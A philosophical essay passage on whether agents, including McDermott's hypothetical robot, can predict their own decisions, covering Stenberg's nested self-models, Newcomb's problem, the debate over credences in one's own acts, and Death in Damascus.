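Akman (2002), in *Mind and Mechanism*, a review of the book, takes the purpose of McDermott's exemption to be the avoidance of an infinite regress. The regress is real, but McDermott describes it wrongly when he says that a complete model of oneself is incoherent. A program can contain its own full text, as the logician Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 with his recursion theorem. Let f be any computable procedure that takes a program text and some data x. The theorem guarantees that there is a program e for which

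e(x) = f(e, x)

for every x. In other words, e does to its own text whatever f does to the text it receives. A programmer can therefore write "obtain my own complete text and do the following with it" as a step in any program, and some working program will do exactly that.

An English sentence shows how this avoids an endless series of copies: *Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the entire instruction. The sentence contains only one quoted phrase and a rule for rebuilding the whole from it. A program can reproduce its own text in a similar way. When it reaches the line for reading its listing, it can treat that line as text and go on to the next one.

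The difficulty comes when the program runs that text to find out what it is about to do. Suppose a program simulates itself step by step in exactly the same situation and answers only after the simulated copy has decided. Let T be the number of steps it takes. The program must simulate all T of the copy's steps and then take at least one more step to answer. T must therefore be at least T + 1, which is impossible for any finite number. Such a program never answers, because the copy starts a simulation of its own, and so on without end. Adding a fast processor doesn't help, because the copy uses it too, and the simulation must include everything that happens on it.

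This argument rules out only a full simulation of the decision the program is currently making. A program might still use a rougher model of itself, prove facts about its own output without running every step, or simulate its decisions at other times. McDermott recognised the last possibility in the AIList Digest post. Richard O'Keefe had objected that self-simulation might not require unlimited resources, and that one would need to know more about the model and the process. McDermott answered that any system can simulate its own past or future decisions as closely as it likes. He thought only simulating the present was pointless, because the robot would start to simulate and find itself simulating the start of a simulation.

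A robot that knows its own code and tomorrow's sensor readings could therefore work out tonight what it will decide tomorrow. McDermott says that the robot will still be free tomorrow and that the simulation's result won't bind it. Even without randomness, the same program can give a different answer tomorrow, because it will have the simulation's result as an extra input. To account for this, the simulation would have to include its own result among its inputs, and the robot would be looking for a fixed point, which is a predicted decision that it would still make after learning the prediction.

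Planning often requires an agent to predict its own later acts. David Sher made this point in AIList Digest's *Even More Free Will* (1988), using the example of chess players, who decide in advance how they will answer an opponent's possible replies. He suggested that people feel free when their models of themselves are wrong. In one of his examples, he notices a knight fork during a game, one he had overlooked in his planning, and has an intense feeling of free will.

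McDermott agreed that an agent can plan its later moves as part of a strategy, or predict them as if they were someone else's. But he rejected Sher's suggestion because he thought mistaken predictions about oneself are no different in kind from mistaken predictions about thunderstorms. He held that a robot with complete knowledge of itself and its surroundings would still have to make free decisions.

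### Robots inside robots

Jim Stenberg, a philosophy student at the University of Alberta, attacks the regress more directly in his master's thesis, *Virtual Reality and McDermott's Model of the Mind* (2005). He first adds a condition that he thinks McDermott left out: at least some of the available actions must lead to different outcomes. A robot falling from an aeroplane without a parachute, braking rockets or a radio can think about many actions, but none will save it, so it has no grounds for believing that it is exempt from causality.

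Stenberg's main objection is that a model can be accurate without being complete. He calls the robot Robbie and describes a series of approximate models of it. The simplest model, R0, detects the bomb, tentatively predicts its own destruction and leaves the room. R0 has the same knowledge and goals as Robbie, but it doesn't model another robot, so it isn't an exact model of Robbie. R1 is a closer approximation that models R0, R2 models R1, and so on.

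No robot in the series is an exact model of Robbie. When Robbie models Rn, its model contains n + 1 nested robots, while Rn's contains only n. An exact match would require infinitely many nested robots. But every robot in the series leaves the room, so Robbie can use any of them as its self-model and correctly predict that it will leave. Stenberg concludes that Robbie can model its own decision accurately, even though some causes of that decision are in the model it uses to make the prediction.

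This refutes the claim that an agent can never predict a decision it is still making, but it does not affect the contrast between R and C. If Robbie correctly predicts that it will leave and then waits to leave, the bomb will destroy it. The series also depends on a robot that chooses without consulting a prediction of its choice. R0 leaves because it compares what would happen if it stayed with what would happen if it left, treating both acts as open. Robbie can predict its act only because it has a good model of a robot that decides in this way.

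### Stenberg's robots face the boxes

Stenberg doubts that the series will always agree, and he uses Newcomb's problem as his example. A very reliable computer scientist has predicted Robbie's choice by putting a duplicate of Robbie in exactly the same situation. She has followed the usual rule for the opaque box, and Robbie wants as much money as possible.

R0 can't work out what the scientist has done. It calls the amount in the opaque box X, compares X with X + $1,000, and takes both boxes.

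R1 simulates R0 and sees it take both boxes. Because the scientist is reliable, R1 infers that R0 would find the opaque box empty, and that R1 too will get only $1,000 if it confirms the same choice. R1 then considers what would have happened if R0 had taken only the opaque box, finds that the box would have been full, and takes only that box.

R2 assumes that the scientist based her forecast on what R1 would do, and infers that the opaque box is full. Nothing prevents it from taking the other box as well, so it takes both.

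The pattern then repeats, with even-numbered robots taking both boxes and odd-numbered robots taking one. The series never settles on one choice, so Robbie has no reason to use one of these robots as its self-model over the next. Stenberg explains that Robbie would do best if the scientist predicted one-boxing and Robbie then took both boxes. But Robbie can't attempt this and still have an accurate self-model, because taking both boxes would falsify the model it based its decision on.

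This leads him to a weaker version of McDermott's conclusion. An agent that uses a causal self-model to choose can't always model its own decisions, so it needs some way of choosing when the model fails. He calls this a "free will module". It may be completely deterministic, and a more powerful computer could predict what it will do, but Robbie can't, so Robbie must regard at least some of its decisions as undetermined. He infers that an agent must be a mystery to itself to be free. This is much closer to Sher's suggestion than to McDermott's own view, since it makes freedom depend on a failure of self-knowledge.

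Stenberg admits that this may be a faulty way to analyse Newcomb's problem, but he thinks it still illustrates McDermott's point. He also thinks there must be other situations that a robot can't model adequately. For example, it might lack time or computing power, or it might gain from being unpredictable to competitors or predators.

### Why the robots alternate

This analysis goes beyond Stenberg's thesis. His series alternates because the robots make different assumptions about the opaque box. R1 assumes that the contents will match its final choice, so it expects the box to be full if it takes only that box and empty if it takes both. R2 assumes that the forecast has already fixed the contents, so it expects a full box whatever it does. These assumptions give different answers to Newcomb's problem, and the series switches between them at each level.

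The table shows which act a robot chooses after predicting its own act. In the second column, the robot treats the boxes' contents as fixed by the predicted act. In the third, it treats them as matching its final choice.

| Predicted act | Chosen act if the contents are fixed | Chosen act if the contents match the final choice | Chosen act in Stenberg's series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two boxes | Two boxes ($1,000 instead of $0) | One box ($1,000,000 instead of $1,000) | One box |
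| One box | Two boxes ($1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000) | One box ($1,000,000 instead of $1,000) | Two boxes |
| Fixed point | Two boxes | One box | None |

A robot that always treats the contents as fixed takes both boxes whatever it has predicted, so it is correct if it predicts that it will take both. A robot that always treats the contents as matching its final choice takes one box whatever it has predicted, and it can correctly predict that too. Both robots have a stable self-model. Stenberg's series has no stable self-model because it uses the third column after a prediction of two boxes and the second column after a prediction of one box.

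The inconsistency already appears in the first two levels. R2 thinks that the scientist looked at the robot one level down and filled the box accordingly. If R1 thought the same, it would conclude that R0's choice had left the box empty, so it would take both boxes, as would every robot above it. If R2 instead reasoned as R1 does, it would expect its final choice to match the forecast and would see that changing to two boxes goes with an empty box.

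Stenberg's description of the scientist gives R2 some reason to do this. The scientist has a duplicate of Robbie that goes through the same stages of reasoning and stops at the same point. If Robbie's last step is to switch from one box to two, the duplicate switches too. The forecast therefore matches Robbie's final decision, and R2 has no grounds for assuming it matches the decision one step earlier. A causal decision theorist can accept all this and still take both boxes, since the duplicate has already chosen. The table shows only that each side has a consistent way of reasoning and that neither way produces an alternation, so it doesn't settle the dispute.

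An agent can therefore model its own decision in Newcomb's problem, though not in every problem. In Death in Damascus, each prediction of the agent's act makes the other act look better, so a robot that always treats the forecast as already made will alternate between the two. Ahmed's Newcomb insurance, described in the previous section, had a similar effect on a person who kept reconsidering. Stenberg may still be right that agents cannot model some of their own decisions, but he needs one of these cases to show it.

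The same kind of inconsistency can make the robots alternate beside the bomb, even though there is no scientist. Suppose R1 uses R0's act as a prediction of its own. R0 leaves the room, so R1 predicts that it will leave and be safe. McDermott's standing order applies only when the model predicts damage, so R1 keeps its current list of actions, which doesn't include leaving. R1 stays and is destroyed. R2 sees this in its model, predicts its own destruction and leaves, R3 stays, and so on. Stenberg avoids this result because each of his robots concludes for itself that it should leave. As before, to avoid the inconsistency, the robot has to compare staying with leaving on the same assumption, which here is that the fuse is burning.

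### What the bomb shares with Newcomb's boxes, and what it lacks

Robbie can have good evidence about what it will do, both beside the bomb and in front of the boxes, but it still has to decide. If it treats the evidence as settling the matter, it may do nothing, and beside the bomb that would destroy it. McDermott's example therefore helps answer the worry that an agent who can predict its own act has no choice left to make, because even if the prediction is correct, its correctness depends on the agent going on to choose.

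In the bomb room, the payoffs don't depend on a Predictor's forecast. The fuse burns at the same rate whatever Robbie or anyone else expects Robbie to do, so leaving is better than staying under every prediction. This is why Stenberg's robots can all agree. In Newcomb's problem, whether the box contains the million depends on the forecast. Robbie therefore has to decide whether to hold the contents of the box constant when it compares its two options, which it didn't have to do in the bomb room. (William MacAskill's Bomb is a different case, in which a Predictor places the bomb according to its forecast.)

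McDermott's definition doesn't settle this question, because it doesn't specify what the symbol R stands for. If R stands only for the robot in front of the boxes, then only that robot's act is open. The duplicate is another agent whose choice already has its causes and effects, and Robbie will take both boxes. A designer could instead have R stand for the program that both robots run. Robbie would then treat both its own choice and the duplicate's as open. The contents of the box would vary with both choices, so Robbie would take one box. Robbie leaves the room with the bomb under either design.

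## Whether one can assign a probability to one's own choice while making it

McDermott's robot may forecast its own act, as long as the forecast doesn't replace the decision. Wolfgang Spohn (1977) held the stricter view that an agent who is still deciding between options should not assign a probability to taking any of them, and Isaac Levi defended a version of it in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). On this view, someone choosing between red and white wine should not think she is 70 percent likely to order the red. If they are right, nobody has to reconcile treating her options as open with believing which one she will take, because she shouldn't have that belief until she has decided.

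### Weak and strong forms

Wlodek Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguished two forms of the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction:

- Weak form: an agent does not assign a probability of zero or one to any of the options she is choosing among.
- Strong form: she does not assign them any probabilities at all.

Act credences are the probabilities an agent gives to her own options while still deciding. Only the weak form allows act credences of 0.7 and 0.3. Both forms concern only the present choice, since Levi lets an agent predict her later choices just as she predicts other people's. Both also allow conditional probabilities, such as the probability that the million is in the opaque box if she takes only that box.

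Levi complained that this weak form is not weak enough. His first objection, which he called a quibble, was that a deliberating agent can be certain she will take one of her options. His more serious objection was that an event with probability zero can still be possible. If someone tosses a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads approaches one half with probability one, but it could still fail to. Levi's own weak form therefore requires only that each option stays a "serious possibility", which means it is consistent with everything the agent fully believes. The correction matters when there are infinitely many options, each with probability zero. It makes little difference to a choice between one box and two, and most of the dispute is about the strong form.

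### Betting on one's own act

Spohn and Levi both start from the idea that a person's degrees of belief show in the bets she will accept. If a bet pays 200 if it rains, and she is equally willing to buy or sell it for 90, her betting rate for rain is 90/200, or 0.45, and this is also her probability for rain. Spohn argued that this method fails when the bet is on something she is deciding whether to do.

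Rabinowicz reconstructs the argument with two bets on an act A, which the agent values at 4 units less than the alternative, B. If she does A, one bet, which costs 10, pays 15, and the other, which costs 4, pays 6. The table shows what she ends up with if A is worth 6 and B is worth 10.

| | No bet | Bet costing 10, paying 15 if she does A | Bet costing 4, paying 6 if she does A |
|---|---|---|---|
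| She does A | 6 | 11 | 8 |
| She does B | 10 | 0 | 6 |

Price divided by prize is two thirds for both bets. If they were bets on rain, anyone who thought rain more than two thirds likely would accept both, and anyone who thought it less likely would refuse both. But she should accept the first bet and do A, which leaves her with 11 instead of 10, and she should refuse the second and do B. The bet has become part of the reward for doing A, so her decision depends on the net gain, which is 5 for the first bet and 2 for the second. We can therefore infer what she wants from her answers, but not how likely she thinks she is to do A.

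Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, find the same limit in the work of Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 proposed measuring belief through choices between gambles. Ramsey later wrote that whether one will perform the act under consideration is "not … an intellectual problem", since one has the power to make it true or false. They conclude that the strong form holds for present choices within Ramsey's method.

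Rabinowicz takes this to show only that bets can't measure the agent's act credence, not that she has none. He first points out that Spohn's argument assumes she will do A if she accepts the first bet. But betting on an act is not the same as deciding to do it, and if she doubts that she will follow through, she may refuse a bet on which she could lose 10. She could be sure of following through if she were certain of her own rationality. But then she could usually work out which option she was going to take, and the weak form rules out certainty about that.

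He then gives a version that doesn't need this assumption. Before anyone offers the bet, she thinks she will probably do B, but once someone offers it, she thinks she will probably accept it and do A. The offer has changed the probability it was meant to measure. Rabinowicz accepts that this leaves her without betting rates for her present options, and concludes that probabilities differ from betting rates. Alan Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), agrees, and gives an example that involves no deliberation. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he had bet a million dollars on it. He plainly has a degree of belief even though a large bet would disturb it.

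The revised argument would also rule out probabilities that nearly everyone accepts. If an agent accepts a bet today on what she will do tomorrow, she will have a motive tomorrow to win it, so by the same reasoning she would have no probability for tomorrow's act either. Rabinowicz considers avoiding this by imagining that she forgets the bet as soon as she accepts it. This works for tomorrow's act but not for an act she is choosing now, because she settles the act and the bet together and has no time to forget.

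Rabinowicz did find one betting arrangement that could, in principle, measure an act credence. The agent promises to buy or sell a bet on A at a fixed price, whichever the other party demands, without knowing which it will be. She therefore gains no motive to do A or to avoid it. Suppose her act credence is 0.7 and the bet pays 10. At a price of 6, buying is worth 1 to her and selling is worth −1. At a price of 7, both are worth zero. If she judges the arrangement by the worse of the two expected values, she will accept it only at 7, which reveals her credence. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare, and that even a slight idea of what the other party wants would give her a motive to do A or to avoid it. The result also depends on how she chooses under ignorance, and under Levi's own rule she would decline. Still, the arrangement shows that an act credence can affect betting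 even where ordinary betting rates fail to measure it.

### Would act credences leave anything to choose?

Levi's own betting argument leads to a different difficulty. Suppose A is worth 10 and B is worth 6, and someone offers the agent a bet that pays 5 if she does A. She can do A and collect the 5, so she loses nothing by paying any price up to 5. Her betting rate for A is then 5/5, or one. If betting rates are probabilities, she is certain that she will do A, and by the weak form B is no longer an option. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so an agent's only options would be the ones it was rational to take. Levi doesn't call this contradictory, but rules of rational choice would then never exclude any option, and he thinks they should at least sometimes do so. He avoids this result by denying that the agent has credences about her own acts.

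Rabinowicz objects that an agent who is willing to do A and take the bet need not be willing to take the bet considered on its own. A motorist stuck behind a slow lorry may want to swerve and accelerate, but if he is unsure he will swerve, he shouldn't accelerate. Levi replies that this changes the case. In his example, the agent chooses among four combinations of act and bet, and she knows she will carry out whichever one she chooses. If she is really choosing only whether to take the bet, then she doesn't control the act, and nobody denies that she can assign the act a probability.

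Levi is right about the choice he describes, but the price an agent will pay for a bet because she controls the outcome doesn't show how likely she thought the outcome was beforehand. He partly accepts this, since he says that if she has a betting rate for A while deliberating, it does not reveal a degree of belief. His argument doesn't reach its conclusion unless probabilities are treated as betting rates. Levi says the argument was always conditional on this, and that he can't blame Rabinowicz for missing it because he had never stated it explicitly.

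Hájek raises several other objections to the argument. A rational agent needn't be certain that she is rational, or that she will still be rational when she acts. Even if she is certain that she will choose rationally, she may not yet know which option is rational, and she may be deliberating to find out. And an option can remain available even when she is sure she won't take it. A diner who is certain that she will choose the red wine can still choose the white. This last objection depends on what "available" means, since Levi counts something as an option only if the agent hasn't ruled out doing it. The objection that she may not know which option is rational doesn't depend on any definition, and it seems enough to block the argument for most real decisions.

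### Whether act credences have any use

Spohn also argued, more simply, that to decide, a person needs to know what is likely to result from each act and how much she would like it. She then picks the act she likes most, "be its probability as it may". The calculation in the opening section supports this, since one-boxing is worth R × $1,000,000 whether the chooser thinks she is almost certain to take one box or almost certain not to. Levi agrees. He calls an act credence a "useless epiphenomenon" if it can't be used to compute the value of an option, though he allows that an agent could have one without being incoherent.

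Rabinowicz replies that even if such probabilities are useless, an agent needn't discard them unless they do harm. Suppose a diner worked out this afternoon, from her past orders, that she would probably have the red wine. When she opens the menu, she still remembers the evidence, and opening the menu doesn't discredit it. He also thinks the probability can be useful. If an option looks unattractive and she is unlikely to take it anyway, she can spend less time on it. The probabilities she assigns to her own acts may also change which option looks best as she deliberates, as they do in Death in Damascus. Spohn answered, in private correspondence with him, that these are facts about the process of deliberation, which decision theory doesn't try to describe. That seems a fair answer to the point about saving time, but it is less convincing for Death in Damascus, where the agent's opinion about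 what she will do affects how much each act seems to be worth.

Hájek lists theories that do give act credences a role. Jeffrey defined the probability of a state given an act as a ratio,

P(state | act) = P(state and act) / P(act),

which has no value if P(act) has none. This is easy to repair by treating the conditional probability as basic, as Ramsey did and as Hájek himself prefers. His point about causal decision theory is harder to meet. If the chooser in Lewis's version thinks that the ways outcomes might depend on her act are correlated with what she will do, she can't assign them probabilities without implying an act credence. Game theory provides another case. In the standard account of a correlated equilibrium, in which players base their moves on a shared signal, every player has a probability for every player's moves, including her own.

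Hájek also borrows a point from Edward Elliott about Leonard Savage's decision theory. The theory doesn't take into account how much an agent wants events outside her control, such as rain, but nobody infers that she has no preference about the weather. Likewise, Spohn's argument is a good reason to leave act credences out of some calculations, but it doesn't show that deliberating agents have none.

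### What else would lose its probability

A ban on act credences would also affect an agent's beliefs about the rest of the world. Hájek imagines choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. Any probability he had for her worrying would equal his probability for going, so on the strong form of the ban he can have neither. If he has a twin who always chooses as he does, he can have no probability for the twin's choice either.

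An imperfect link is enough. If an event E is more likely when the agent does A than when she doesn't, then, as Rabinowicz points out,

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E | not A)] / [P(E | A) − P(E | not A)].

Someone who has all three probabilities on the right therefore also has an act credence, so the strong form can hold only if the agent lacks at least one of the three.

Hájek finds it just as strange that the probability should disappear and come back. In one of his cases, someone studies the tastes and habits of an unidentified agent, works out what that agent will probably choose, and then discovers that she is the agent. It would be odd if her estimate vanished at that moment. Its disappearance would also break the usual rule that probabilities should change only in response to evidence. He thinks that people can plainly compare the probabilities of their own options while deciding. A diner can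 judge that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port, and more likely to have the wine and port than to drink a shot of petrol.

In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) reply that such gaps are ordinary. Until lunch, Miss Marple was 75 percent confident that the butler did it. At lunch she learned something important, and now she is pacing the garden, thinking it over. It would be misleading to report that she is 75 percent confident, and she has not yet reached a new figure. If she thinks that a guilty butler would kill again, her opinion about a second murder is suspended too. The example makes the gaps look less alarming, but Marple is reconsidering because she has new evidence, while the diner may have learned nothing new about herself when she opens the menu. Liu and Price need some other reason to think that deliberation suspends the diner's opinion.

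### Beliefs that make themselves true

The philosopher James Joyce replied to Levi in 2002 that act credences are part of what makes a person an agent. Liu and Price set out his argument in detail. Joyce separates an act A from the decision to do it, written dA. An agent who regards A as under her control is certain that she will do A if she decides to, and that she won't if she decides against it. It follows that

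P(A) = 1 × P(dA) + 0 × P(d not-A) = P(dA).

If an agent is 70 percent confident that she will decide on A, she must be 70 percent confident that she will do A. In Joyce's account, she does have some confidence about her decision while she deliberates, and her confidence in A rises as A comes to look better than the alternatives and falls as it comes to look worse. Deliberation normally ends when she is certain of one decision or the other, and therefore certain of what she will do.

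On most subjects it would be irrational to believe whatever one likes, but Joyce argues that an agent's beliefs about her own decisions are different. The argument uses an idea that David Velleman called epistemic freedom. If a person knows that believing something would make it true, and that believing the opposite would make the opposite true, she can justifiably adopt either belief, whatever her other evidence, because the evidence will support the belief she adopts once she holds it. Both predictions are then fixed points. Joyce concludes that an agent can be free to settle her beliefs about her own decisions and still have good grounds for them at every stage.

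Joyce agrees with Spohn that act credences do nothing to justify a choice. He regards "I am likely to do this, so I should" as a fallacy. This reasoning is close to that of McDermott's alcoholic. Joyce uses act credences to explain how the choice comes about.

An agent can control her choice without assigning it a probability. As Liu and Price note, a person can be certain that she will do A if she decides to, without having any probability for deciding to. Joyce's argument therefore rests on his account of deliberation, in which confidence about the decision grows until it becomes the decision. His argument also covers only some self-predictions. When a diner infers from her past orders that she will have the red wine, her belief doesn't produce the order, and she may still choose the white. The freedom Velleman describes applies instead to the belief she forms by making up her mind.

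### From "what will I do?" to "what should I do?"

Hájek suspects that many people accept the crowding-out thesis because of a vague idea about free agency, which he parodies as a wave of the hand and a mention of Kant, but he also replies to more careful versions. Huw Price argued that an agent has no evidence, from her own point of view, about how she will choose. Hájek answers that she has the same record of her past behaviour that everyone else has, and can also notice a slight inclination that nobody else can see. Price also argued that her authority over her own acts overrides any evidence-based forecast. Hájek replies that, if so, the onlookers should be the ones without a probability, since they lack the best information. Jennie Louise discussed the idea that deliberating means treating oneself as an agent, while predicting means treating oneself as an object moved by causes. Hájek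 replies that friends predict each other's choices all the time without denying that they are agents.

In their later defence, Liu and Price accept that the deliberator knows something special about herself, and ask how she comes to know it. They use Richard Moran's version of what philosophers call the transparency of self-knowledge. If someone asks whether you believed yesterday that it would rain, you search your memory. If someone asks whether you believe it is raining now, you consider the weather rather than examine your mind. According to Moran, the same happens with action. "What am I going to do?" becomes "What am I to do?", and you answer it by considering what would be good or worthwhile. Your answer does tell you something about yourself, but you learn it by deciding what to do.

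They illustrate this with a guest at a bed and breakfast. Each morning the owner asks the guest whether he wants toast and whether he expects to order toast the next day. The guest's predictions keep turning out wrong. Eventually the owner asks whether he will have toast today and whether he expects to order toast today. The guest can answer the second question only by deciding the first.

Liu and Price think an agent can't assign a probability to its own choice while making it because it is responsible for that choice. A phone in a guest's pocket might predict from his past breakfasts that he will order toast, but the phone isn't responsible for the order. As long as the guest is responsible, he can't let the evidence settle what he will order. Liu and Price consider this a deeper reason than a limit on attention, which could also explain the difficulty if choosing took up the part of the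 mind that weighs evidence.

Transparency also explains R's mistake beside the bomb better than a ban on probabilities does. R answered a question about its own future as it would have answered one about C. But transparency concerns how an agent should settle a question while deliberating. It doesn't show that a forecast she made an hour earlier no longer exists. Liu and Price allow that she may keep a record of such a forecast, but they deny that it has its usual authority while she decides.

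### The marathon

In *Deliberation and prediction*, a reply published alongside Hájek's paper, Vavova objects that he never considered the most plausible version of the thesis. His examples are easy choices, such as wine and dinner. She takes a harder one from Berislav Marušić, in which a woman who has kept about 30 percent of her past exercise resolutions is thinking of training for a marathon. If she believes she will keep this resolution, she goes against her evidence, but if she believes she will probably give up, it is hard to see how she can sincerely resolve to train.

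In a second case, the woman never breaks her resolutions, but the race admits runners by lottery and her chance of a place is 30 percent. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on her running in both cases. Vavova argues that the woman should not treat the two cases alike, because sticking to the training is up to her and winning the lottery isn't. If she treats her own perseverance as a lottery, she makes a mistake about what she controls and may bring about her own failure. Vavova sees the same danger for a woman considering a career in philosophy who knows how many women have left the field.

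She doesn't want anyone to ignore the statistics, since a smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can arrange support and avoid starting the attempt in a stressful month. She concludes that deliberation "complicates" prediction, so that a probability bears differently on a person's thinking when the outcome is up to them.

Vavova is right that Hájek's examples leave out the cases where self-prediction does the most damage. Her proposal also drops the claim he attacked, since she accepts that a deliberating agent can rationally have a probability for what she will do. She admits that her cases don't show exactly how the 30 percent should count, but they reveal a limit to Joyce's account, in which the belief makes itself true because the act depends only on the present decision. Deciding to train today doesn't guarantee months of training, so the runner can't adopt whichever belief she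 likes.

### Which disagreements are about words

Much of the dispute between Levi and his critics is about what a credence is. If it is by definition a disposition to accept ordinary bets, the strong form is true and Rabinowicz's objections don't refute it. But if a credence is the strength of a belief, the betting arguments show only that credences are sometimes hard to measure.

Liu and Price interpret Joyce's disagreement with Levi and Ramsey in a similar way. Joyce counts an intention as partly a belief about what one will do, so for him deliberating is a way of arriving at predictions. Levi and Ramsey separate intentions from beliefs and hold that a belief about the act comes only after the intention. Both sides agree that the agent doesn't reach her decision by weighing evidence about what she will probably do. "Deliberation" is also ambiguous between the whole period of thinking,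 during which half-formed intentions can give rise to credences about her own act, and only the moment at which she makes or revises an intention.

Other disagreements would remain even if everyone used the words in the same way. One is whether a deliberating agent may still rely on evidence about herself. Joyce holds that she is entitled to ignore it. Liu and Price go further and say that she cannot rely on it while she deliberates. Hájek thinks that her past behaviour is still evidence and that a probability based on it is perfectly good. Another disagreement, raised by the cases of the worried wife and the twin, is whether a person should lose her opinion about other people because it is linked to a choice she hasn't made yet. The answer affects what she can believe about the opaque box.

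### A chooser who knows the Predictor's record

Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem, as usually stated, is not a proper decision problem. He reads the Predictor's record as giving the probability of a choice given the forecast. For example, 90 percent of the people the Predictor forecast as one-boxers might have taken one box, and 90 percent of those it forecast as two-boxers might have taken both. An evidential decision theorist instead needs the probability of the forecast given the choice. To calculate that, the chooser must also assign a probability to the forecast itself, which commits her to an act credence. The table gives two examples.

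| Probability that the Predictor forecast one-boxing | Implied act credence for one-boxing | Probability that the forecast is right if she takes one box | Probability that it is right if she takes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.988 |

So the same record can mean very different things to two choosers, depending on what they expect of themselves.

The difficulty disappears if the record directly gives the probability of each forecast given each choice. R did this in the opening section, where the Predictor is right about 90 percent of one-boxers and 90 percent of two-boxers. An evidential decision theorist can then compare the two options without an act credence, using a form of calculation that Levi himself allows. The two-boxer's dominance argument doesn't need an act credence either, so the two decision theories still seem to conflict even if the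 strong form is true. But the chooser can't accept 90 percent both for choices given forecasts and for forecasts given choices, because by a calculation that Rabinowicz describes, the two figures together would give her an act credence of exactly one half.

The strong form has an odder consequence for her. Let E in the formula above be the million's being in the box, and let R be 0.9. Then

P(one-boxing) = [P(million) − 0.1] / 0.8.

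If she thinks the million is there with probability 0.34, her act credence for one-boxing is 0.3. To have no act credence, she must therefore have no opinion about how likely it is that a box sealed before she arrived contains any money, even though an observer with the same information could have an opinion. That is hard to accept, and it seems a better objection to the strong form than the problem it has with bets.

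A chooser who does have act credences can use the formula in the other direction, to calculate the probability of the million from them. If she is 70 percent confident that she will take one box, that probability is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 0.66, and it changes with her confidence. Hájek sees nothing wrong with this. Vavova holds that she can have the same figures as a bookmaker but should use them differently. Even if most people like her take both boxes, that is no reason for her to regard her own choice as already made.

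Joyce (2007), in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?*, responds to Jeffrey's doubt that someone who faces such a strong correlation between her act and the prediction can see herself as choosing freely. Joyce argues that she can, because making up her mind creates new evidence about her act, which outweighs any earlier correlation between acts and states. He concludes that Newcomb problems are real decisions and count against evidential decision theory. On his argument, deciding to take one box entitles her to believe that she will, but it doesn't affect whether the million is inside.

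## How beliefs about one's own choice affect the decision

A chooser who has an act credence can use the Predictor's record to work out how likely the million is, as described at the end of the previous section. Suppose the Predictor is right about 99 percent of one-boxers and 99 percent of two-boxers, and let x be her credence that she will take one box. Then

P(million) = 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x) = 0.01 + 0.98x.

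Causal decision theory uses this probability to value both options, so one-boxing is worth $10,000 + $980,000x and two-boxing is worth $11,000 + $980,000x.

| Credence in one-boxing | Probability of the million | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.892 | $892,000 | $893,000 |
| 1 | 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

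A causal decision theorist compares the two values within a row, where two-boxing is always worth $1,000 more. An evidential decision theorist values each act assuming she will do it, so she compares one-boxing in the last row with two-boxing in the first. Those figures are $990,000 and $11,000 whatever her current credence is. Her self-prediction therefore greatly changes how much she expects to win, but it doesn't change what either theory recommends.

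A causal decision theorist who begins undecided expects to win about half a million dollars. As the argument for taking both boxes persuades her, she becomes more confident that she will take both, and so more confident that the opaque box is empty, until she expects only about $11,000. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that this kind of deliberation can settle without difficulty, since her growing confidence never makes her think that taking one box would be better. If she instead persuaded herself that she will take one box, she would raise her estimate of what is in the opaque box without adding anything to it.

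### Death in Damascus

An agent's beliefs about its own choice can change how it ranks its options when neither option is better in every case. The best-known example comes from a 1978 paper by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man rides to Aleppo, where Death knocks on his door the next day. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo.

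Gibbard and Harper then suppose the man knows that Death works from an appointment book based on highly reliable predictions made weeks in advance, and that a person dies if and only if the book correctly lists where he will be. Let survival have a utility of 10 and death 0, let the journey to Aleppo reduce utility by 1, and let the book be right 90 percent of the time about people in either city.

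| | Book says Damascus | Book says Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 10 |
| Go to Aleppo | 9 | −1 |

If x is now the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo, the probability that the book says Aleppo is 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), or 0.1 + 0.8x. Causal decision theory gives these values:

- Damascus: 10 × (0.1 + 0.8x) = 1 + 8x
- Aleppo: 10 × (0.9 − 0.8x) − 1 = 8 − 8x

If he is certain that he will stay in Damascus, Aleppo is worth 8 to him and Damascus 1. If he is certain that he will go to Aleppo, Damascus is worth 9 and Aleppo 0. Whichever city he expects to be in, he has reason to prefer the other. If x is his probability of going to Aleppo, the two cities are equally valuable when 8 − 8x = 1 + 8x. This gives x = 7/16, at which each city is worth 4.5.

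In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is better by $1,000 in both columns of the payoff table, so the probabilities of the columns don't affect the ranking. In the man's case, staying is better by 11 if the book lists Aleppo and worse by 9 if it lists Damascus. The ranking therefore depends on how likely each city is to be listed, and the man's opinion about that depends on what he expects to do. This is hard to reconcile with Spohn's view that a person making a decision has no use for act credences.

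Evidential decision theory avoids this problem because it assigns a value of 1 to staying and 0 to going, whatever the man currently expects. He will probably die in either city, and staying saves him the journey.

### Jeffrey's test of a decision

Jeffrey's evidential theory seemed to recommend one-boxing. In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, he added a test called ratifiability. An option is ratifiable if it would still look best to an agent who had made a final decision to take it. To apply the test, the agent supposes that she has made the decision, uses the probabilities she would then have, and compares carrying out the decision with doing something else at the last moment.

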